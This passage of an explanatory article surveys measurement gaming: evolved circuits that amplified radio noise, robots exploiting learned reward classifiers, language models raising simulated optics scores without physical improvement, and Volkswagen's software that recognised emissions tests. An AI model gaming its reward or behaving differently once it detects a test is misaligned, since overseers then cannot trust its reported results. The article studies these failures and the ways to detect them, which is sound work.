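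score = a + k × [f(min) / f(max)] × [f(target) − |f(target) − f|], if f is above 60 Hz;

score = a, otherwise.

Here a is the output's average amplitude, f is its average frequency, and f(min) and f(max) are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. The ratio f(min)/f(max) is 1 for a steady signal and falls as the signal wavers. The last bracket equals f up to the target of 25,000 Hz, then falls to zero at 50,000 Hz. The constant k is the converter's output in volts per hertz. The converter gave 3 volts at the target frequency, so k was 3/25,000, and a steady signal at that frequency scored 3 points on top of its amplitude.

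The table applies the formula to four invented outputs, on the assumption that amplitude counts in volts.

| Output | Amplitude | Frequency | f(min)/f(max) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Noise that the converter reads as under 60 Hz | 0.03 V | – | – | 0.03 |
| Amplified radio signal | 0.03 V | 22,000 Hz | 0.8 | 2.14 |
| Oscillator on target | 0.10 V | 25,000 Hz | 1.0 | 3.10 |

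Layzell rewarded amplitude to get the search started. Transistors oscillate only if their operating voltages are just right, which almost never happens by chance. When he rewarded only genuine oscillation in preliminary runs, the search had nothing to improve on. He therefore gave credit for any output, even noise. Of the next 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators, within 1% of 25 kHz and with an amplitude of at least 100 mV.

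Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope, which plots a signal's voltage over time, showed only 10 to 50 mV with a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The formula gave credit for amplitude by itself, so amplifiers scored better than silent circuits. A copper track on the circuit board, connected to an open switch, could serve as an aerial and provide the amplifier's input. The resistance at that switch was at least 100 million ohms, so even a very faint signal could move the voltage. Once the amplified signal passed the converter's 10 mV threshold, it also earned credit for frequency if it held fairly steady for 2 milliseconds, which is only 50 cycles at 25 kHz.

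The oscilloscope played no part in the score, so its readings are good evidence that these circuits did not oscillate properly. They are therefore a documented case of an algorithm gaming a measurement on laboratory hardware. The evidence that they were radios is less direct. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came near and fell when that person was earthed, which fits an aerial with a very high resistance. But Bird and Layzell write only that it "seems" the circuits amplified radio signals, and they report neither how many did so nor a trial with the computers switched off. That trial would have been more decisive. If a circuit had amplified a steady 25 kHz signal from a computer, it would have looked like a perfect oscillator on the oscilloscope, and only switching off the computer would have shown that it was not one.

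Layzell had expected some interference. British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz and can leak into a circuit as hum, so he put the 60 Hz floor into the formula to exclude it. The floor did not exclude interference at higher frequencies. The 100 mV requirement would have excluded signals of 10 to 50 mV, but he applied it when he judged the results, not in the score. If the score had included it from the beginning, the search might have found stronger amplifiers, or it might have found nothing.

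Popular accounts have simplified the story. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a single circuit that passed a computer's hum into the oscilloscope, whereas the paper describes several circuits and a score that came from the frequency converter. Bird and Layzell welcomed the result because they wanted to know how evolution produces new senses, and the radio, though it failed as an oscillator, was a sensor that nobody had designed.

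### Circuits that depended on the laboratory

The oscilloscope had caused trouble in Layzell's earlier work on the same board, when he evolved a NOT gate, a circuit whose output is high when its input is low and vice versa. The search could use two transistors. It gave each candidate 100 inputs in random order, half high and half low, and scored the difference between the output voltages for high and low inputs, up to a maximum of 140,000. After about 2,500 generations, it had found a circuit that scored around 133,000 with no connection to the 0-volt line, which current normally needs to complete its path.

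The current was flowing through the oscilloscope, which Layzell had connected only to watch the output. The oscilloscope's input has a resistance of 10 million ohms, but it let through enough current for the gate to work. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. Bird and Layzell add that a simulated version worked once it included a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

The score, which came from a converter card in the computer, was correct, because the output did invert the input as long as the oscilloscope was attached. But Layzell wanted a circuit that worked without the oscilloscope, and he had tested the two together. He could never have discovered this by looking at the oscilloscope's screen, so an instrument that stays connected during the search is not a fully independent check, even if its readings never enter the score. He had prevented a similar problem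 elsewhere by putting a large resistor on the input line, so that no circuit could draw its power from the test signal.

Replacing components would not have exposed the problem either. Layzell swapped the gate's transistor board for others and got almost identical scores. But when he replaced the oscillators' transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency shifted by as much as 30%, enough to move a 25 kHz oscillator to 17.5 or 32.5 kHz. Each test therefore misses a kind of dependence that the other finds.

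Despite good power supplies and extensive filtering, some of the oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains. Bird and Layzell describe one of these in detail. When they set it up again, it ran whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if the program set the board's switches in a different order from the original. They suspect that it depended on some initial condition, such as a stored charge, which only the original order produced. The small electrical disturbance from disconnecting the iron was apparently enough to end that state. The circuit was fragile, but it deserved its score because it really did oscillate.

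Jason Lohn, who led NASA's evolvable systems group, told Salon about experiments in which researchers had mistakenly powered circuits through a faulty wire. When they repaired the wire, the most promising circuits often stopped working. This is an anecdote without data, but it fits the Sussex results.

### Thompson's chip

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a circuit that Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, evolved on a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The search could use 100 cells, each reacting within a few nanoseconds, but no clock or components outside the chip. Many people thought that such fast cells could not time such slow signals without a clock or outside components.

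This experiment did include a case of measurement gaming, though it is less well known than the chip itself. Each candidate received five half-second bursts of each tone. A circuit called an integrator added up the output voltage during each burst, and the score was the difference between the totals for the two tones. A circuit that merely copies its input should score zero, because the tones were square waves, which are high half the time at any frequency. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Thompson's calibration constants imply that its reading was about 0.7% higher for the slower wave. Copying the input therefore earned a small positive score, and the search got stuck on circuits that did this. Thompson fixed the problem by scaling the two readings until a plain copy scored exactly zero. Anyone who builds a score can run the same check by scoring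 a design known to be useless.

With the scores corrected, the search took two to three weeks and 5,000 generations to produce a circuit that switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. The circuit also gave steady, correct outputs for tones not used in the search, above 4.5 kHz and below 1.6 kHz. Only 32 cells mattered. A few of these had no wired path to the output, but performance got worse when Thompson fixed their state. He suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

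The circuit worked over the 10 °C temperature range that had occurred during the search. When he warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it by opening the windows on a chilly evening, the output began to flicker. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score on a different part of the same chip. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

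Thompson's chip is an example of fragility rather than measurement gaming. It did distinguish the tones, and its weakness shows only when the conditions change. A better instrument would have lowered the radios' scores but confirmed the chip's.

### Varying the conditions during the search

To get circuits that work more widely, Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, kept at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that exploited the peculiarities of one chip would then do badly on the others, even if nobody had identified those peculiarities. The 60 Hz floor, by contrast, worked only against interference that somebody had foreseen.

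However, the method works only for conditions that differ between tests. Ten chips in one room would all receive the same radio signals. To rule out the radios, Layzell could have run part of each test with the neighbouring computers switched off. The computer that ran the search had to stay on, so he would also have needed to shield it or move it further away.

Layzell thought that testing on several devices at different temperatures was the only practical way to get reproducible circuits with a wide operating range. Varying the temperature of a single device would be too slow, and rapid changes could damage it. But he worried that the method would rule out useful physical effects that conventional designers had not yet discovered. That is a drawback for research in unconventional electronics, but it hardly matters to a company that wants to sell 10,000 copies of a circuit, because the company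 can't use an effect that exists on only one chip.

A longer sampling window would probably have exposed the radios without any change to the laboratory, because a wavering signal would have more time to reach a low f(min) and a high f(max). But it would also slow the search. The NOT gate that relied on the oscilloscope took up to 100,000 trials to reach a first stable prototype. That many oscillator trials take about 12 minutes at 7 milliseconds each, including the settling pause, but would take 28 hours with a one-second window. Giving the long test only to the best circuit of each generation would be faster, adding about 33 minutes over 2,000 generations.

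Retesting removes only scores that were high by luck. In the NOT gate search, it showed that the top scorers in most of the first 2,000 generations had been lucky, but a circuit that worked as a radio would pass every retest as long as the computers whose signals it picked up stayed on.

Detaching the oscilloscope or swapping the transistors to test a finished circuit takes minutes. But if the circuit then fails, the whole search has produced a design that nobody can use. It is better to run both tests at intervals during the search, so that designs that depend on the oscilloscope or on particular transistors lose their advantage early. Designers of evolved antennas have used a staged version of this idea. Derek Linden, an antenna engineer interviewed by Salon, ran promising designs through a second, more accurate simulator before he built any for real tests.

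### Accelerators and automated laboratories

Search programs now also tune particle accelerators and run laboratory experiments, where they adjust an existing apparatus instead of designing a circuit. *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation With Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation* (2026) points out that the scores these programs use tend to be single numbers that software extracts from spectra or microscope images, and that this extraction can fail.

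The clearest example comes from the ARES accelerator at the DESY research centre in Hamburg. *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of setting five magnets so that an electron beam hits a screen at the right position and size. A camera films the screen, and software fits a spot to the image and reports the spot's position and size in both the horizontal and vertical directions. The score is the average difference between these four numbers and their targets, so lower is better.

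When the beam misses the camera's field of view, the software still reports four numbers, but they are false. One of the methods, Bayesian optimization, builds a statistical model of the score from the settings tried so far and uses it to choose the next one. Given false readings, the model predicted good scores in the region where the beam was outside the camera's view, and the search converged towards that region. This is measurement gaming by an algorithm, although Kaiser and colleagues describe the mechanism without saying how often it occurred.

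The team responded by applying a fixed penalty whenever the camera detected no beam. The search was no longer drawn to the blind region, but a constant penalty doesn't indicate which way the beam lies, so the program took many arbitrary steps until the beam reappeared by chance. The team therefore aligned the beam before the trials on the real machine. A neural network that had learned the task in simulation usually recovered a lost beam in a few steps, presumably because it had learned how the magnets steer the beam. Like Layzell's 60 Hz floor, the penalty covers only one failure that the software can recognize. A beam partly outside the picture might still count as detected and produce a distorted reading.

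Accelerators also have ordinary instrument faults that no search has selected. *The Fermilab Main Injector* (2013) reports that a loose connection in a beam-position monitor at Fermilab led to an orbit that was wrong by up to 15 mm. Staff discovered the error while using newer, more precise monitors. They noticed later monitor failures quickly once they had a display of where the machine was losing beam, because a fault in a position monitor does not affect the measurement of beam loss, which is a different physical quantity.

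Work published in 2026 covers precautions and simulations more than new cases on real equipment. That may partly reflect what researchers choose to write up. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems and found that such episodes mostly circulate as informal anecdotes.

*OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how often scores mislead an automated experimenter. Language models ran three kinds of simulated optical experiment: shaping a light beam, scanning a surface in three dimensions, and interferometry, which measures differences in light waves. After each step the model received a score, while a separate calculation, hidden from the model, compared the result with the true answer. When the models received only the score, 23.6% of their decisions raised it without any physical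 improvement. This increased to 39.0% when the instructions told them to prioritize an immediate rise in the score.

In matched runs, the researchers gave the same models both the score and separate readings of specific physical conditions, such as how much light fell outside the intended area. The two rates were then 0.9% and 1.9%. In a further test, the rate was 39.5% without the readings, 11.6% when they were merged into one number, and 2.3% when they were kept separate. The readings therefore helped, and they helped more when they showed which condition had gone wrong.

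Not all of these decisions were measurement gaming. In beam shaping, the score rose because it underweighted stray light, which is closer to a wrong proxy. In surface scanning, the apparent coverage could grow without any more valid depth measurements, which does fit the definition. The rates apply only to the simulations. The team later ran fixed procedures from the simulations on real instruments and checked the surface scans against a laser profiler that had not been used to choose the procedures. In the main configuration, the chosen procedure reached the required accuracy with 60% of the allowed light patterns, compared with 96% for a standard method. These tests show that the procedures work on hardware, but they did not measure how often a model would be misled there.

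On a real accelerator, conditions can also drift while the search is running. *Bayesian Optimization of The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider Luminosity via $s^*$ Control* (2026) reports tuning nine settings over 60 trials. The score came from a Faraday cup, a device that catches the beam and measures its charge. The beam intensity fluctuated during the work, and the team could not exclude outside influences, so a higher reading might have come from a change elsewhere in the machine. They therefore applied the optimized settings again in three machine configurations to check their effect. This helps to separate the effect of the settings from drift. If the same cup supplied the readings, however, the check would not rule out a measurement error caused by the settings themselves.

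In simulation, researchers can avoid this difficulty because they know the true state of the machine. *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms* (2026) describes AI agents that write procedures for starting up a simulated storage ring, a circular accelerator that keeps a beam in orbit, with some deliberately defective instruments. The score depends on the ring's actual errors, which the agents cannot see. It ranges from 1 for complete correction to −1 if the errors at least double, with 0 meaning no net improvement. An agent gains nothing from a good reading on a broken monitor, so the search favours procedures that detect or work around the fault. On a real ring nobody knows the true errors, so a procedure developed this way can be relied on only for the kinds of faults its designers simulated.

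## Measuring whether a robot has done its task

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a score for each attempt, and the simplest score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In a simulation, the program can read the position of every object and compute this score exactly. On a real robot, engineers have to build a success detector from switches, cameras or other sensors. Singh (2021) calls this a hard problem in itself in *Real World Robot Learning* and mentions laboratories that used thermal cameras to track liquids and motion-capture sensors to track objects.

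Like the evolved circuits, a robot arm can physically affect the measurements used to score it. It can block a camera or hold a pose that an image classifier wrongly labels as success.

### Switches, grippers and cameras

A contact switch registers a touch only where it is mounted, so the hobbyist's Roomba could avoid triggering its bumper by driving backwards. His post gives no count of collisions, but a camera above the room could have shown whether the robot hit fewer things. The current in the wheel motors would also have been a better signal than the bumper, because it rises when an obstacle stops the wheels, whether the robot is moving forwards or backwards.

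A simple way to check a grasp is to measure the gap between the gripper's fingers. If they close completely, they are probably holding nothing. But this check can miss a thin object and does not identify what the gripper holds. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) took simulated attempts that a robot's own detector had passed and tried to separate the real successes from the false ones. Readings from the robot's joints helped, but the useful signal lay in speed differences of about one part in a thousand, which a noiseless simulator can resolve but a real robot's sensors would not. Undetected false successes enter the training data as examples for the robot to imitate.

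Google's large grasping experiments added a test with two pictures. In the 2016 experiment, which collected about 800,000 grasp attempts, the arm rose out of the camera's view after each attempt, and the camera photographed the bin. The gripper then opened to drop whatever it held, and the camera took a second picture. If the pictures differed, something had probably fallen from the gripper. The arm could not block either picture or fake success by its position, and pushing objects around during the grasp could not make a failed attempt look successful, because both pictures were taken afterwards. The test takes extra time, and it shows only that the gripper held something, not whether it was the right object. It also works only when the result remains after the arm has left. One of Singh's simulated tasks was to hold a tennis ball 20 cm above a table, which no picture without the arm could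 confirm.

### False successes when real ones are rare

At the start of training nearly every attempt fails, so a detector judges far more failures than successes. Suppose 2% of attempts succeed, and the detector passes 95% of successes and 5% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed, and the detector passes 19 of them. It also passes 49 of the 980 failures. The robot therefore receives 68 rewards, 49 of them (72%) for failures.

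More generally, let p be the true success rate, s the share of successes that the detector passes, and f the share of failures that it passes, known as the false-positive rate. Then

share of rewards that go to failures = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp].

The table gives this share for s = 95%.

| True success rate | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 72% | 34% | 5% |
| 10% | 32% | 9% | 1% |
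| 50% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |

Lowering the detector's false-positive rate, or starting the robot from human demonstrations so that it succeeds more often from the beginning, would help much more than making the detector catch every success. Catching every success would hardly help, because 49 of 69 rewards would still go to failed attempts.

The false-positive rate also changes as the robot learns. Suppose the arm hides the target in all 49 of the failures that passed, and training makes every rewarded behaviour ten times as common. Of the next 1,000 attempts, about 190 succeed and in 490 the arm hides the target. The success rate has risen from 2% to 19%, but the detector now passes 60% of failures instead of 5%.

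Random errors in a detector can hurt a robot's performance even when nothing learns to exploit them. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes a system in which a planning model gives a robot one command at a time and moves on when a detector reports that the command is complete. The researchers corrupted the detector's output with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%. Errors at 10% did not hurt performance. At the higher rates, false reports of success hurt it badly, probably because the planner moved on too early, while missed successes hurt it only moderately. One reason missed successes mattered less is that the injected errors were independent, so a detector that misses half of all successes would miss the same one four times in a row only about 6% of the time. A real detector that misses a success because of poor lighting is likely to miss it again at the next check.

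### The Berkeley goal classifier

Many tasks have no convenient switch or gap to measure, so researchers train an image classifier on pictures of the finished and unfinished task and use the probability of success it outputs as the reward. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, found that a robot could exploit such a classifier. *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes Singh's 2019 description of the failure. The robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. It failed to do so, but the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 because the program had found a "peculiar way" to move the arm that resembled none of the failures in the training pictures.

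The run was most likely a simulation, although Singh's description doesn't say so. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) reports the same failure on a task called Pusher, where a fixed classifier's score reached its limit although the block was not at its target. Singh's thesis groups Pusher with a maze and an "ant" that has to reach a goal, and credits later improvements with making learned rewards workable on real robots. Gymnasium's *Pusher*, a standard task of the same kind, is also simulated. The physical pushing task in the group's 2019 work used a mug and a coaster, not a green object and a red marker. The main evidence for a physical run is that the clip's file name includes "pr2", the name of a real robot, but simulators have models of that robot too. In either case, the algorithm gamed the measurement, since a perfect measurement of the object's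 position would not have rewarded the arm's odd pose.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) tested a remedy on a physical Sawyer arm. The classifier continues to train while the robot learns, using pictures from the robot's own attempts as examples of failure. If a strange pose scores 1.0, pictures of it soon enter the training set as failures. Pictures of real successes enter it as failures too, so the program also selects the pictures that the classifier rates as the most likely successes, and a person labels them.

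Choosing pictures this way makes good use of the person's time. With the detector from the 2% example, labeling 50 randomly chosen attempts would expose two or three false successes, while labeling 50 attempts that the detector had passed would expose about 36. The Berkeley team needed only 25 to 75 labels per task.

The three physical tasks were to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The robot failed every trial with a fixed classifier and succeeded in every trial with the full method, ten per task. Each half of the method, used alone, worked on some tasks and failed on others. Ten successes in ten trials leave some doubt about the true success rate, because a robot that succeeds 74% of the time would get that result about one time in twenty. The 0% results do not prove that the robot exploited the fixed classifier on hardware,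 since a robot that learned nothing would also score 0%.

The cloth task also had a misleading proxy, the position of the robot's hand. For comparison, the team trained a robot on a reward based only on that position. The hand moved to the right place, but the cloth did not end up over the box.

### Human judges and a blocked view

Asking people whether a robot has done its task works only if they can tell from the picture. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on human judgments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watched two short clips and chose the better one, a model learned to predict these choices, and its predictions became the reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object.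 OpenAI lists the robot tasks as simulated, so this was not a physical hand.

The human judges were part of the measurement, and they had only a single view, which gives little information about depth. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate distance. A second camera at a right angle would be a more general fix, provided the hand could not mislead the judges in both views at once. More labels from the same camera would not have helped, because the judges would have made the same mistake each time.

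People also see only a small part of what the robot does. In OpenAI's example of a simulated backflip, a person spent less than an hour making about 900 comparisons, and the learned model scored the rest of the robot's experience, which totaled about 70 hours.

### Vision-language models as judges

Some systems still train one classifier per task. *PAKT* (2026) teaches robots assembly jobs such as inserting pegs and computer memory modules. It feeds images from the robot's wrist cameras into a classifier and gives a reward of 1 when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85. A high threshold reduces ordinary false positives, but no threshold would have stopped the Berkeley exploit, which scored 1.0.

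Other researchers want a single model that can judge any task from video and a written instruction. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) tried general vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, as the only source of reward for robots that began with random movements. The robots quickly found behaviour that these models scored as success even though the robots had not done the task. The researchers then trained a smaller model specifically to estimate progress, and included failures in its training examples. To create these failures, they inserted random movements into expert demonstrations in simulation, and played short stretches of real videos backwards so that the robot appeared to undo its work.

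With SOLE-R1 as the only reward, robots learned 24 of 40 tasks across four simulators and a real-robot setup, while they learned fewer than ten with the strongest alternatives. The evidence from the real robot is weaker because each task there had only one training run. The reversed videos also show only positions that a competent robot passed through, so they would not include a pose as odd as the one in the Berkeley run. The random movements in simulation may include some poses like that.

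Progress labels for the real videos are based on elapsed time. In a demonstration of 101 frames, frame 51 counts as 50% complete, even if the arm has paused or the hard part is still to come. This makes labelling easy, but the model learns a rough proxy for progress.

### Opening the wrong drawer

A judge may also recognize an action but miss that the robot has performed it on the wrong object. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced a reward model of that name, reported this fault in another, RoboReward. In cluttered scenes, RoboReward often gave the top score of 5 out of 5 when the robot handled something other than the target bowl, while Robometer rarely did.

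In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) then found the same weakness in Robometer. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open, and trained it on Robometer's scores. The simulator kept a separate record of which drawers moved. Before training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and only the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training on Robometer's scores raised correct openings by 10.2 percentage points and wrong ones by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of the task instead raised correct openings by 13.9 points and wrong ones by 1.6.

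They then ran the trained robot programs on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training.

| Reward used in training | Correct drawer opened | Only the wrong drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting program) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

On the real arm, Robometer training produced 14.2 percentage points more wrong openings than training on the simulator's record. The 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so the effect is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain. The measurement gaming arose in simulation and carried over to laboratory hardware, though it was only partial, because the robot also got better at the real task.

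Engineers could easily miss this fault. They would normally check whether the reward model separates successes from failures and whether the success rate rises in training, and Robometer passed both checks. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but it outscored a randomly chosen wrong-drawer opening only 54% of the time, barely above chance. The overall figure was high because wrong-drawer openings were about 17% of failures, and successes outscored the other failures about 91% of the time.

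The false-positive rate can vary widely between kinds of failure. Robometer's published training method ends an attempt once the model's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a set of simulated drawer attempts, this test counted 89% of wrong-drawer openings as successes, compared with 73% of real successes.

Luo and colleagues explain why correct and wrong-drawer openings both became more common with a standard result about training that keeps a robot close to its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by exp(score/β) and rescales the total to 100%. A smaller β lets training change the behaviour more. If β is 0.25 and correct openings score 0.6, wrong-drawer openings 0.55 and other failures 0.1, then starting frequencies of 17%, 14% and 69% become about 45%, 30% and 25%. Wrong-drawer openings roughly double, even though correct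 ones score higher, because both replace failures that score much lower.

Engineers can use this as a test before training, by sorting the untrained robot's attempts by outcome and checking whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. On a second simulated task, where the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a decoy alone, Luo and colleagues used the rule to predict which of three arrangements the robot would exploit. Training raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The test requires engineers to know which outcomes to look for, and it may miss an exploit that the untrained robot never produces.

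The fix changes the images that Robometer receives. After each attempt, the simulator redraws the scene with every object the instruction does not name back in its original place. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looks as if nothing had moved. This removed nearly all of the increase in wrong openings without lowering the success rate, and it required no human labeling. But it does not discourage a robot from opening both drawers. In simulation, the share of attempts that moved the wrong drawer at all still rose by about five percentage points, about as much as with the simulator's own record.

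All of this training took place in a simulator, where redrawing the scene is easy. A laboratory that trains on a real arm would have to edit the camera images or reconstruct the scene, and the robot could learn to exploit errors in that step too. For a drawer, a position sensor on each runner would be simpler and more reliable. A draped cloth has no runner to put a sensor on, so tasks like that will probably still depend on cameras and on people who check some of the results.

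## Testing vehicles and engines that can recognize the test

In the best-documented case of measurement gaming in a deployed product, engineers rather than a learning algorithm did the optimizing. From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that kept nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions low during the official test but not on the road. The evidence comes from university researchers who measured the exhaust in traffic, computer scientists who analyzed the software, and the detailed statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed to when it pleaded guilty.

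The laboratory instruments correctly recorded what came out of the tailpipe. But regulators wanted clean exhaust in ordinary driving, and they sampled only about half an hour of driving on a test stand. Volkswagen exploited the choice of when to measure, which is part of the measurement pathway. An instrument that recorded the exhaust on every journey would have removed the advantage, so this was measurement gaming and not a wrong proxy.

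### The driving cycle and the cost of clean exhaust

In the laboratory, the car's driven wheels turn on the rollers of a chassis dynamometer while the car stays in place. A driver follows a prescribed schedule of speeds, called the driving cycle, and analysers sample the exhaust. The main US cycle, FTP-75, imitates a city trip with frequent stops and includes both a cold and a hot start. It takes 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 mph. Regulators publish the speeds and conditions so that anyone can repeat the test and get comparable results.

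A diesel engine can reduce NOx in several ways, but each has drawbacks. Exhaust gas recirculation feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers NOx but produces more soot. The soot collects in a filter, and the engine has to burn it off about every 500 km. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000. A storage catalyst traps NOx for 30 to 300 seconds, and then the engine must run on a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to clean it. This uses more fuel and makes more soot.

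Larger engines inject a urea solution into the exhaust instead. According to the statement of facts that the US Department of Justice and Volkswagen agreed to in 2017, engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, reduced the injection on the road. Using less urea allowed a smaller tank, which left more room in the trunk, and longer intervals between services.

One pass through FTP-75 covers about 1/11,000 of a car's required 120,000-mile life. A car that cleans its exhaust only during the test therefore avoids nearly all the fuel use, wear and urea consumption that constant cleaning would cause. A mechanism that does this is a defeat device, which US law defines as one that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions such as starting the engine or protecting it from damage.

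### How Volkswagen's software inferred a test

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015. As quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the notice lists the signals the software used: steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure.

*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explained how the software combined them. The researchers studied firmware, the program stored in the engine's computer, along with technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts had traded online. The documents carried the copyright of Bosch, which made the computer. The researchers could not confirm with Bosch that the documents were genuine, but they checked key parts against the code.

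The software set a variable called the "acoustic condition" to 1 for a test and 0 for the road. The variable defaulted to 1 whenever the engine started with its coolant, fuel and oil between −50 and 140 °C and an air pressure of at least 795 hectopascals. Nearly every start meets these conditions, except at altitudes above roughly 2,000 metres. The software then checked for signs that the car was not in a test.

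From 2007, the software detected tests mainly by the distance the car had covered. It stored several profiles, each giving the smallest and largest distance a car could have travelled at each moment of a known test. If the car went outside a profile's bounds, the software ruled out that profile for the rest of the drive. Once it had ruled out every profile, it switched to road mode. At the average speed of the FTP-75 test, a car covers 5.7 km in ten minutes, whereas at 110 km/h it covers 18 km. A car on a motorway would therefore soon leave the FTP-75 profile, but one in slow city traffic might stay within some profile for much longer.

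Volkswagen's software started each car in test mode and switched to road mode only when it detected evidence that the car was not being tested. This was presumably because running in road mode during a test could have lost Volkswagen its permission to sell the car, while running in test mode on the road only caused extra wear. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode. According to the Department of Justice, they decided to start the cars in road mode instead and to add a check of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a dynamometer. Volkswagen later installed the new software in existing cars during maintenance and told owners and regulators that it was an improvement.

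Contag and colleagues found a steering check in four firmware images, all apparently from December 2014 and for the VW Passat. The check applied to three of the ten profiles and ruled them out if the steering wheel stayed more than 20° from centre for about a second. One of these profiles was loose enough to match ten different test cycles. It would also have matched much ordinary driving, so the software needed another signal to distinguish that driving from a test.

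The court record and the firmware give consistent dates for the appearance of the distance check. The engineering firm IAV admitted in its plea agreement with the Department of Justice that in November 2006 one of its employees drafted a change to the "acoustic function" for Volkswagen. The earliest firmware in which Contag and colleagues found the distance check dates from May 2007.

They also wrote a program to search for such checks automatically. It successfully analysed 924 of 963 firmware images, averaging under two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406, or 44%. In 333 of these, at least one profile was active, and in the other 73, all the profiles were switched off. They also confirmed that in 247 images the test decision changed the settings for exhaust recirculation. The images came from enthusiasts and a portal for repair shops, and one image can run in any number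 of cars, so the 44% is not an estimate of the share of Volkswagen's cars affected.

The search covers only distance profiles, so it would miss a simpler device the researchers found by hand in the Fiat 500X. The car's engine computer had two sets of rules for cleaning the storage catalyst, which the Bosch documents labelled "homologation" (official approval) and "real driving". The first set stopped requesting cleaning 1,600 seconds (about 27 minutes) after the engine started, or after the car had used 1.3 litres of fuel. The European test cycle of the time lasted just under 20 minutes, so it would have ended before the timer ran out, and the car would not have needed to detect the test. Fiat Chrysler had stated in 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test.

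### The 1998 settlements and the first portable instruments

Truck engines had raised a similar problem two decades earlier. In the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), the government accused seven manufacturers of selling 1.3 million heavy-duty diesel engines with defeat devices. Together, the manufacturers held 95% of the US market for such engines. The engines met the NOx limit in the 20-minute federal test but emitted up to three times that limit on the highway. The government estimated that they emitted 1.3 million tons of excess NOx in 1998 alone.

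These engines only had to recognize a common kind of driving that the test left out, not the test itself. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Engine Manufacturers to Pay $83.4 Million in EPA Fines* explains that the test simulated stop-and-go city driving, and DieselNet describes how the engine's computer switched to a fuel-saving mode with high NOx on the highway.

The manufacturers denied breaking the law and, in Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*, accused the EPA of betraying them. If the EPA did know about the designs, it shares the blame for keeping a test that no longer predicted highway emissions. Either way, the test did not measure emissions in the fuel-saving mode.

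The companies agreed to pay an $83.4 million penalty and to pass additional tests. They also had to fund work on measuring exhaust in traffic, and they hired West Virginia University to propose a mobile system for it. Daniel Carder, a member of the university's team, later led the group that exposed Volkswagen, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA*.

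### The West Virginia road tests

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, measured the exhaust of three diesel cars with a portable Horiba analyser. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, commissioned the work with an award that Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put at about $69,000.

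The five test routes in California included a highway, three city centres and a mountain road. The team also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, tested two of the cars on the official cycle in its own laboratory.

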